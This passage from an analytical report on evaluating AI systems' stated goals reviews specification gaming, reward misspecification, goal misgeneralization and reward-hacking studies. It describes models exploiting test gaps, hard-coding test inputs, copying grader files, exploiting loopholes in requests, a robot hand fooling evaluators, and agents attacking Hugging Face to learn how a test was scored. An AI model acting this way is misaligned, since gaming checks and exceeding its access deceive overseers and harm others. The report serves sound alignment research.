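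For premise 3, this means that an evaluator who lacks the code is at less of a disadvantage than it appears. An exact rule helps prevent mistakes mainly when people compute with it rather than just read it, and there are few signs that the designers did much of this computing before training. Most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study ranked states instead, and most of the driving rewards fail the pencil check. If the designers rarely computed with their rules, their mistakes can't show that people fail even when they do such computing.

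### Classic failures as honest statements

The table lists what agents in five well-known cases of specification gaming would have said about their goals if they could have spoken honestly, assuming that each had learned its flawed objective as its goal. The statements and verdicts are this report's own analysis, and nobody has tested them on real evaluators.

| Case | Honest statement | Does it expose the problem? |
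|---|---|---|
| A robot hand hovers between the camera and a ball, so that it seems to hold the ball | "I want you to believe that I grasped the ball." | Yes, at once |
| The Lego arm flips the red block over | "I want the underside of the red block to be high up." | Perhaps, if the reader wonders why the underside matters |
| The CoastRunners boat circles in the lagoon | "I want as many points as possible." | No |
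| A simulated robot that should walk hooks its legs together and slides | "I want to move forward as far as I can." | No |
| A driving reward ranks crashing halfway above staying parked | "I want to get along the route and avoid crashing." | No |

The hand's statement reveals the problem because it includes something nobody asked for, a belief in the evaluator's mind. A reader can object to that without knowing any robotics. The statement is also more useful here than the reward would have been, because no line of code would have shown the designers that the hand would learn to fool them. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the hand learned from human feedback, which trains a reward model to predict people's judgments.

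The Lego statement contains a clue, since people who want a block stacked rarely mention its underside. If the system had simplified its statement to "I want the red block to be high up", the clue would have disappeared and the goal would have sounded like part of the intended task. An evaluator who knew the task might still notice that the statement leaves out the blue block, but this check depends on having a definite task to compare the statement with. If an AI has broad aims, there is no obvious limit to what a statement of its goal should mention.

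The boat's statement is unobjectionable. Readers would take it as a wish to race well, because they expect points in a racing game to come from racing. OpenAI's researchers made the same assumption about the score itself. The goal is a bad one because of a fact about the game, the row of targets in the lagoon. The walker's problem has even less to do with its goal. Krakovna and colleagues attributed its behaviour to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. A system could perfectly describe the goal of moving forward without telling its listener anything about sliding.

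In the driving case, the statement mentions both things the designers cared about but doesn't specify how much of one the system would give up for the other. P23's reward sounds just as harmless in English: "I like being fed and watered best, and I quite like being either." The code gives the trade-off in numbers, so an evaluator who has only the sentence does lose information here. A stated comparison would restore it, and "I would rather crash halfway than stay parked" is as alarming as anything in the table.

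Readers of a stated goal therefore tend to notice when it includes something unwanted, but to miss omissions, bad trade-offs between things everybody wants, and consequences that depend on facts neither party has mentioned. Most of the famous cases involve these less visible problems, since designers would probably have noticed an objective that explicitly included something bad.

Missing conditions are hard to notice in code too, but its readers know that the computer won't supply them. People who hear a sentence are used to filling in the gaps, because speakers expect them to.

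Even the hand is a less clear case than the table suggests. Its behaviour would also fit the goal "I want high ratings for grasping", which sounds harmless. Whether an honest statement of the goal exposes the flaw depends on which of these goals the training produced, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which it was.

### Loopholes between people

People fill gaps in each other's instructions charitably because it usually works, but they also know how to exploit the wording. In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) describe a mother who tells her daughter, "When I come back, I don't want to see anything on the floor," and returns to find all the toys in a heap on the bed.

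Bridgers and colleagues surveyed 260 parents about 425 children. The parents reported that 60 percent of the children exploited loopholes in requests or had done so in the past. The behaviour typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and tapered off around nine or ten. One child, told to do some reading, read a sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch.

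In a second study, 55 adults read short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused, or found a loophole. They expected the loophole to get the child into less trouble than refusing, by about two thirds of a point on a four-point scale, and they expected the parent to find it funnier. Bridgers and colleagues propose that loopholes arise when a person's goal conflicts with a request and the person is under pressure to cooperate. A longer paper, *Loopholes*, supports this by showing that people expect others to use loopholes most when goals conflict and refusing would have bad consequences. It also describes a more serious case from the Russian Revolution, in which officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath.

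The Cossacks understood their officers, and the daughter probably knew what her mother meant. A listener who shares the speaker's background can still exploit a loophole unless they also want to do what the speaker meant.

Language models can behave in the same way. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as they could while also complying with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 to give. In a separate multiple-choice test, the same model always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one.

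Other models, including most of the Qwen family, usually gave more than one. Some of these, including Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited a different loophole more than they exploited "some". Choi and colleagues wrote tax rules of the form "A and B or C", whose result depends on which two conditions the reader groups together. They swapped the tax rates to see whether a model would change its reading to suit its client. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the experimenters supplied the conflicting goal, so the results show that such models could exploit loopholes, but not how often they did so in ordinary use.

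This research concerns requests rather than stated goals, and a system that tells an evaluator what it wants isn't looking for a loophole in its own sentence. But the findings do apply to one reassuring goal, "I want to do what you ask." That could describe a cooperative listener or one who will exploit a loophole, like the child who puts the toys on the bed. According to Bridgers and colleagues, the difference is whether the listener has another goal that conflicts with the request, which an honest system could disclose. If the child said, "I want to do what you ask, and I want to go on playing," the parent would know to check how the request had been carried out.

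### Testing what AI companies have written

Companies that train AI systems now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents can be used to test how well people and AI systems find flaws in objectives written in ordinary language. They use the same sort of words as the goals an AI system reports, although no system reported them.

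Readers often disagree about what such words require. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and had five language models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. One rule required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models disagreed about it in over 85 percent of cases. Some of this disagreement may come from confusion about how the rule applies to a chat about something unrelated. Still, "I desire solely humanity's benefit" is close to what a worried evaluator would most like to hear, and it does very little to establish which actions would be consistent with it.

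In a small example from the same paper, the researchers told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that it was running a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had reported a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It eventually released them because it reasoned that keeping them longer might do more harm than good.

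He and colleagues found that disagreement usually fell when they told the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly. Telling a system to read "benefit" narrowly may change how it applies a rule it has been given, but someone evaluating a stated goal can't impose a reading in this way, because they need to know what the system already means by the word.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for problems in model specifications on a much larger scale. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. They gave these to twelve models, whose answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Three AI judges then compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's specification.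 The judges' majority faulted all five answers on 9.7 percent of the requests where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues found that the specification's own principles conflicted in some of these cases.

The judges agreed only moderately, even though they had the whole document to read. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, but another failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The honest statements in the table were also least helpful about omissions like this one.

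Readers may agree only because they fill the gap in the same way. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between AI judges to find the unclear parts of a written constitution, and requires judges from different companies because related models share biases. Human evaluators have a similar problem. If they all assume that a spotless kitchen still has food in it, their agreement is no evidence that the system assumes it too.

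Models' behaviour is also indirect evidence about the text of a specification, since models may disagree because of how their makers trained them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, so they examined the text of OpenAI's Model Spec (August 2026 version) directly. They split it into 405 rules, grouped the related ones and had Claude Opus 5 search each group for pairs that no response could satisfy together. For each pair it reported, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolved the conflict.

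| Method, each using Claude Opus 5 | Contradictions reported | Confirmed by two human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets the whole document | 9 | 0 |
| A single prompt contains the whole document | 16 | 0 |
| Grouped rules, no proof required | 221 | 3 |
| Grouped rules, with a concrete situation and proof | 13 | 5 |

In one confirmed case, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. Under one rule, the model should translate without comment, and under another, it should point out false premises. Each rule seems sensible on its own. OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them, so the contradictions had apparently remained in a document that OpenAI regularly revises.

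The 218 false alarms in the third row partly support reading loosely worded goals charitably. Most of those apparent conflicts disappeared once the reviewers considered an exception, a worked example or a response that satisfied both rules. Context clarifies loose wording when it is available, but a one-sentence goal comes without exceptions or worked examples.

The last two rows suggest that an evaluator who hears a goal should try to describe a case in which the system gets exactly what it says it wants and the result is bad. Asking the model for a concrete situation and an argument raised the share of correct reports from 1.4 to 38.5 percent. Xie and colleagues had an easier version of this task, because a contradiction requires two rules and both are written down. Their method would pass a consistent goal with terrible consequences, such as getting as many points as possible.

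## Knowing what will pursue the goal

Getting as many points as possible is a harmless goal for most players of CoastRunners, but not for a player that can find and exploit the lagoon. A goal's consequences depend on what its pursuer can do and which options it has. According to Premise 2, one of the designers' advantages was that they knew the optimizer, so it matters how much that knowledge helped them.

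### What designers gained from knowing the algorithm

Booth and colleagues also ran computer experiments in Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water world their 30 participants used. They gave each of the reward's four numbers one of nine values between -1 and 1, then threw out rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and counted the steps on which the agents were fed over 2,000 episodes of 200 steps.

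They then changed one setting at a time and trained new agents on the same rewards. One setting was the discount factor, which determines how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. The longest walk between food and water on the larger grid is 16 steps. A reward that far away keeps 85 percent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, about 3 percent at 0.8, and almost nothing at 0.5. The other setting was the learning rate, which determines how far the agent revises its estimates after each experience.

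The comparison of algorithms used a smaller set of 107 rewards because training took longer. These rewards came from the participants' sessions, and all were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners. Each was tested with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

If some rewards are better than others, they should rank higher no matter what learns from them. Booth and colleagues checked this with Kendall's tau, which compares how two rankings order every pair of rewards. Tau is 1 if both rankings always rank the same reward higher, -1 if they never do, and about 0 if they agree half the time. The last column shows the share of pairs on which the rankings agree, which is (1 + tau) / 2 if ties are ignored.

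| Rewards | Settings compared | Tau | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | -0.01 | 50% |
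| 107 | PPO and DDQN | -0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | -0.06 | 47% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | -0.08 | 46% |

Knowing that one reward beat another under DDQN would therefore not help predict which would win under A2C. One participant's reward produced DDQN agents that were fed for an average of 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 steps per episode. With A2C, the same reward produced agents that were fed for an average of 107 steps over all 5,000 episodes.

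Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, since ten agents give only a rough average and many rewards may be about equally good. But Booth and colleagues retested the most extreme cases, with 30 more runs for the algorithms and 1,000 for the Q-learning settings. The gap between DDQN and A2C shrank but remained large, and the other differences also persisted.

These results are weaker evidence about dangerous goals than they might seem to be. The score covers everything an agent did during training, so a slow learner scores badly even if it ends up behaving well. In the easy layouts, all 107 rewards favour the right behaviour and a perfect optimizer would do equally well with any of them, so the differences there come from how well each algorithm learned. An evaluator is less worried about an agent that never learns to eat than about one that competently does something harmful. The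 discount factor is a partial exception because it can change which behaviour is best under the reward. For example, an agent that gives almost no weight to food 16 steps away has little reason to walk there.

Still, the experiments show that a designer can't tell from an algorithm's name which reward will work with it. Participants had picked their own algorithms, and some relied on hearsay to set them up. P25, for example, said, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important." Of the 24 practitioners in the survey, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The algorithm was useful to them mainly because they could run tests with it, which is a separate advantage already covered by premise 2.

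### When a more capable agent finds a worse option

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a more worrying way the optimizer matters. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on the same reward. The largest agent had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the smallest, depending on the task.

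In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merged and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

Some invented numbers show how a car can raise the average speed, and so the reward, by not merging. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars drive at 27 metres per second. If it stays put, its passenger never gets home, but the other 20 cars drive at 30, and the average over all 21 is higher, at 600/21, or about 28.6.

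With five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse by the true measure, and with four of those five the drop was abrupt. Agents behaved acceptably up to a certain size, but larger ones behaved in a qualitatively different way.

Some of these cases are more convincing than others. In the Covid task, the reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals were visibly under strain, and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions might cause unrest, but many people would call it good policy.

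In Riverraid, greater ability helped when the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible and the true measure was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, although some exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. With a different Riverraid reward, larger agents caused no problem, but longer training did. The reward and the true measure rose together at first, and then the true measure fell.

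Testing only small agents would have given a designer little reason to worry. In most of the tasks, the flawed reward and the true measure were strongly correlated, even in agents that exploited the flaw. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends won't catch every such shift. They also tried to flag bad agents automatically by comparing each one with a smaller, trusted agent, but each method performed close to chance on at least one task.

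### Mixed results in language models

The agents in that study were tiny by current standards. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran the closest equivalent with language models in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests their programs passed. The tests had three known gaps. One let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers counted a solution as an exploit if it passed at least 80 percent of the flawed tests and less than 10 percent of a complete set.

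After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the tests 8 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for one with 7 billion and 65 percent for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as "threshold-like". Three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steady increase, and the result comes from one type of task with planted gaps.

The same experiments show how much the model's behavior depends on the options open to it. Beigi and colleagues copied the 14-billion-parameter model after it had begun exploiting the tests and trained the copies under different rewards. When they closed two of the gaps in the tests, the model moved to the remaining one. When they based its reward on the complete tests, its exploit rate fell from 40 to 3 percent. When they then brought back the flawed tests, the rate rose to 25 percent within 22 training steps, compared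 with 164 steps the first time. Anyone who had observed the model only under the complete tests would have wrongly concluded that its tendency to exploit tests was nearly gone.

There was some warning, however. The researchers regularly asked the model about a fixed set of bad solutions that passed the flawed tests. About 40 steps before it began exploiting the tests regularly, it could already identify over a third of these solutions as wrong and explain how they would pass the tests. This favours an evaluator who can ask questions over a designer who only watches behaviour.

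Other studies find that stronger models do better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the researchers hid tests that combined those features. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed more of the hidden ones. Even the strongest passed a smaller share of the hidden tests than of the visible ones.

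Part of that gap is probably poor engineering, because a weak model can try honestly and still fail to make the features work together. Other cases were deliberate exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. The gap also grew with the size of the task, widening at the 90th percentile of runs by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close it.

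A model's training may affect whether it takes shortcuts more than its ability does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had similar success rates, 87.9 and 88.5 percent, but o3 took a shortcut in 11.8 percent of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model differed even more. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts 13.9 percent of the time, and the other 0.6 percent. The two also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

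Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on these, including Opus 4.5, whose rate was 1.2 percent. The rise for Opus 4.5 alone could be chance, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be. A model's low rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on harder ones.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less exploitation in larger models that handle both images and text, though the rate was still 11.9 percent in the best case. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier studies in which larger models did worse, better or about the same. Another review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), draws no general conclusion about the effect of size from rates that researchers measured on different models and tasks.

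So Pan and colleagues' finding is a reason not to judge a goal by what a weaker system did with it, but it doesn't establish that stronger systems generally exploit flawed objectives more. When a stronger system states the same goal, an evaluator can't assume that the goal will lead to the same behaviour, and doesn't know whether to expect better or worse.

### The reward and the goal that training produces

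Reward designers can specify a correct reward and still get an agent that pursues something else. An evaluator who has an accurate statement of the AI's goal avoids this difficulty.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. During training, it shared the world with an expert bot that always took the right route, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route. The agent followed this bot too, steering skilfully around the obstacles but losing more and more points, although it could observe its losses.

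The reward was correct throughout. But while the expert was there, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" led to the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from high scores which of them the agent had learned. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system that received correct feedback in training competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend in a new situation.

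Language models can also learn something unintended from an accurate reward. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models were correctly rewarded for answering A, but they learned to choose by position. Changing the training method can reduce the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds it under a standard method that trains agents for the highest average reward. Methods that focus on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though not perfect.

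A designer therefore has to predict which goal a reward will produce and what a system with that goal will do. An accurate stated goal removes the need for the first prediction. If the agent in the sphere world could say "I want to go wherever my partner goes", an evaluator would know that it had learned the wrong goal. Nobody could find this out by studying only the reward function, because the reward function is correct.

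The statement also has to be accurate, which honesty alone doesn't ensure. Both descriptions fit everything the agent did in training, so a system that inferred its goal from its own past behaviour could sincerely report the wrong one.

This advantage doesn't account for the designers' poor record either, because Booth and colleagues and the review of driving rewards both judged the rewards themselves rather than the agents trained on them. The designers in those studies had written rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, and an evaluator still has to notice when a stated goal does the same.

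### Options that nobody can list

In Hungry Thirsty, participants could have calculated what a perfect optimizer would do. The agent had six actions, and each layout of the smaller grid allowed only 64 situations (16 squares, with the agent hungry or not and thirsty or not).

No such calculation is available for a general AI system that can write software, use the internet and talk to people. A highly capable system is useful partly because it may find solutions that people haven't thought of. If an evaluator could list every plan the system might follow to cure a disease, there would be much less need for the system.

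In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' apparent motive was to find out how a test was scored. Someone who heard an agent state that goal might have expected it to read the test's code, but probably not to join hundreds of other agents in attacking another company. The benchmark's developers had no complete list of the agents' options either, so people who write objectives for the most capable systems have already lost this advantage. It belongs mainly to designers who work in small simulated worlds.

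If "a known optimizer" in premise 2 means a known algorithm, not knowing the algorithm puts the evaluator at very little disadvantage. Knowing it gave designers little help in foreseeing what would happen, so their mistakes can't show that people fail even with such help. The evaluator's main disadvantage is not knowing what the system could do. None of these experiments measures how large that disadvantage is, but it should be small for a program that can only sort email and much larger for a system with abilities its evaluator lacks.

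The loss should also grow with capability, because a more capable system has more options that the evaluator hasn't considered. This holds even if stronger systems turn out to exploit flawed goals less often. An evaluator's approval of a goal therefore applies only to a particular system pursuing it. Raising the average speed of traffic was an acceptable goal for Pan and colleagues' small agents but a bad one for their large agents, although the wording of the goal would have been identical.

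## Judging outcomes instead of wording

If the same wording can describe a harmless goal in one system and a harmful goal in another, an evaluator may learn more from what the system does than from how the goal is worded. Reward designers test their work by watching what the system does, and according to premise 2, these tests are one of their advantages. According to premise 3, someone evaluating a stated goal doesn't have such tests.

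### The design loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BIRD and describes the usual way of designing rewards, in which someone proposes a reward, trains an agent on it, evaluates the agent's behaviour, revises the reward and trains again. Researchers sometimes call this loop "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

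Language models now do much of the work of designing rewards. In the Eureka system, a language model writes eight reward functions at once, and the software trains an agent on each. In one run, a robot arm had to press a button, and all eight rewards passed a check for coding errors. The agent trained on the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward and sent a record of that agent's training back to the language model, which wrote a revised version.

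Training shows which of the eight rewards work, so nobody has to predict it. But the loop corrects behaviour, and the written objective can stay as flawed as before. The BIRD paper tested four methods of revising rewards on ten robot-arm tasks and measured how far the revised rewards were from those supplied with the tasks. Across the 40 combinations, five rounds of revision brought the reward significantly closer in one case and took it further away in ten. The supplied rewards aren't a perfect standard, so some of this drift may be harmless. Still, the agents improved even though their rewards generally didn't move towards the supplied ones. Similarly, researchers tuned the driving rewards until the car drove well, but those rewards still ranked crashing above staying parked.

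The developers also tried testing rewards before training. They checked whether each reward gave more to a scripted expert than to an agent acting at random, and all of the roughly 600 rewards tested passed. Almost any reward would presumably pass this test, so it was too easy to expose subtler problems.

### Watching and still misjudging

Krakovna's collection of specification gaming cases can't show how often people overlook a problem in behaviour they observe, because it leaves out behaviour that nobody recognised as wrong. To measure that, researchers have to choose the behaviour regardless of whether anyone objected to it.

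BIRD's developers did this on a small scale. Two of them watched 257 clips of simulated robots, chosen to cover a range of benchmark scores, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully the robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

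| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation, such as opening a drawer | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Classic movement and balancing tasks | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assisting a patient, such as scratching an itch | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| A humanoid walking or crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

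On the assistive tasks, the raters were too generous. The robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but from that camera distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. Force is even harder to see. One robot that learned to scratch an itch scored well on the reward supplied with the task, but it once pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

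The humanoid tasks have the lowest correlation, 0.26, but this seems to be mostly because the score is flawed. It rewards staying upright and moving forward, and the raters didn't consider much of what they saw to be walking or crawling. Nine of the 67 humanoid clips earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To confirm that the score was flawed, the developers wrote two simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The raters had noticed a loophole just by watching, so the low correlation is poor evidence that recognition fails.

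This is a very small study. Both raters helped write the paper, and the humanoid clips cover only two tasks. The interval for the assistive tasks ranges from no relation to one nearly as close as in simple manipulation. On clips both raters saw, their rankings were similar for completion (0.83) but less so for naturalness (0.54).

Replacing the human viewer with an AI model doesn't obviously help. Claude Opus 5 also rated the clips, and on the highest-scoring ones its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. People who inspected the clips also noticed that some camera views had hidden the outcome from the AI judge, which had scored those clips anyway.

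An evaluator can therefore recognise a bad outcome only if the harmful part of it is visible. The same applies to a plan described in words. "I will scratch the patient's arm" leaves out the force, as the video does, but an evaluator needs no expertise to reject "I will press with the weight of 300 kilograms."

### Finding the bad case yourself

Siu's capture-the-flag experiment left open whether people would judge rules better if they could try them out. A year later, members of the same group tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) with 55 adults, most of whom judged ten rules each. To win, the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red agent. A rule was valid if every path that satisfied it led to a win.

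A control group only gave a verdict on each rule. Two other groups had to draw three paths on the map that obeyed the rule and won before calling it valid, or one path that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule, while the other group got no feedback.

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40, but didn't significantly improve their verdicts. The control group got 62 percent right, compared with 66 percent for people who drew paths without feedback and 67 percent for those who drew them with feedback. Guessing between the two possible answers would have produced about 50 percent. But each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, and individual scores varied widely, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage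 points.

In the group without feedback, about a third of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. People who drew paths that obeyed a rule were more likely to approve it, which was correct when the rule was valid and wrong when it was invalid. Those who wrongly approved an invalid rule had understood it well enough to follow it, but they hadn't found a path that followed it and lost.

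The instructions probably contributed to the reversal, because people needed winning paths to approve a rule, and they look for those anyway. Hurley and colleagues suggest that making examples may also have fixed people's attention on a few possibilities. One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught. The researchers propose training people to look for edge cases, or having software show them some.

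### Cases that software finds

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PICK, a tool of the second kind. A user describes a rule in English, and a language model writes several formal versions of it. PICK then computes concrete cases that some versions accept and others reject, and the user decides whether each case should count. PICK discards any version that conflicts with the user's decisions twice.

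One of the rules in the experiments concerned variable names, the labels that programmers give to stored values. A name had to start with a letter or an underscore, and could continue with any number of letters, digits or underscores. The table gives the four formal versions in words and shows how they apply to four cases invented for illustration.

| Version | a1 | 7a | _a | _ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
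| Any letters, digits or underscores | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A letter, then letters or digits | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| A letter, or underscores followed by a letter or digit, then anything allowed | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| A letter or underscore, then anything allowed (correct) | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |

Most people checking the rule would think of a name like "a1", but all four versions accept it, so it can't show which is right. The name "_" separates the correct version from one that looks almost equivalent. Few people would think to try it, but anyone who reads the instructions carefully can judge whether it should be accepted.

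Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people with programming experience, recruited online. Some problems used regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. Others used access policies, which determine who may do what with which files or equipment. Each kind of rule was tested on three groups of 50 people. The control group read the candidate versions and chose one, or answered that none was correct. The other two groups judged cases with PICK, and only one of them could see the candidates. The table shows the percentage of people who reached the right answer.

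| Problem | Read the candidates | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting access | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Gradebook access | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Network access | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People using PICK did better on every problem, and eight of the 14 differences from the control group were statistically significant. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference. Experience with the notation did little to help people who only read it. In the control group for regular expressions, 13 of the 50 people said they used them regularly, but none of the 13 solved both the dates problem and the one about words made of a and b.

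The dates problem is the closest to judging a bad goal, because every candidate was wrong and the right answer was to reject them all. In the control group, 32 of the 50 people chose one of the wrong candidates. With PICK, about two thirds of people rejected every candidate.

Some of that success may come from a tendency to reject too much. On the access policies, people using PICK were two to four times as likely as the control group to eliminate every candidate, although one was correct. In pilot rounds, a single disagreement eliminated a candidate, but so many people eliminated all of them that the researchers raised the threshold to two. People evidently misjudge even short, complete cases fairly often. But this error is the opposite of the affirmation bias of people who read rules, and wrongly rejecting a safe goal usually does less harm than approving a dangerous one.

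PICK also helped people who couldn't read the notation. Fifty people with no assumed training used it on three problems in linear temporal logic, which is related to the notation used in the capture-the-flag studies. They were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 percent for trained people in two earlier studies. But the trained people had written their own formulas, which is harder than judging cases.

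### Whether the search makes the difference

One explanation of these results is that people had to find the revealing case themselves when they drew paths, whereas PICK found it for them. They needed foresight to draw a path that obeys a rule and loses, but only recognition to judge a lone underscore. If this explanation is right, an evaluator who is given revealing cases should do much better than we would expect from the reward designers' record.

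The experiments differ in other ways that could explain the results. Checking a path of up to 30 steps against a rule and a map is much more work than deciding whether "7a" is an acceptable name. PICK's users didn't have to draw a conclusion from the cases, because the software kept count for them. The study of PICK also had over three times as many people in each group, so it could detect smaller effects.

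PICK's users also chose among candidates, whereas Hurley's participants judged a single rule. This difference matters for stated goals because PICK finds revealing cases by checking where candidates disagree. The underscore comes up only because the candidates disagree about it. An evaluator who hears one goal has nothing to compare it with, so similar software could not identify which of the many outcomes that satisfy the goal deserve attention.

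He and Dragan's experiment with robotics experts helps separate these explanations, because the experts designed their own rewards instead of choosing from a list, and only the method of picking traffic scenes varied. The algorithm's scenes worked well, which supports the idea that finding the right case is the hard part, although the study was small and didn't include scenes picked by people. But that algorithm, like PICK, started from rival interpretations of what a person wanted and searched for situations where those interpretations conflict.

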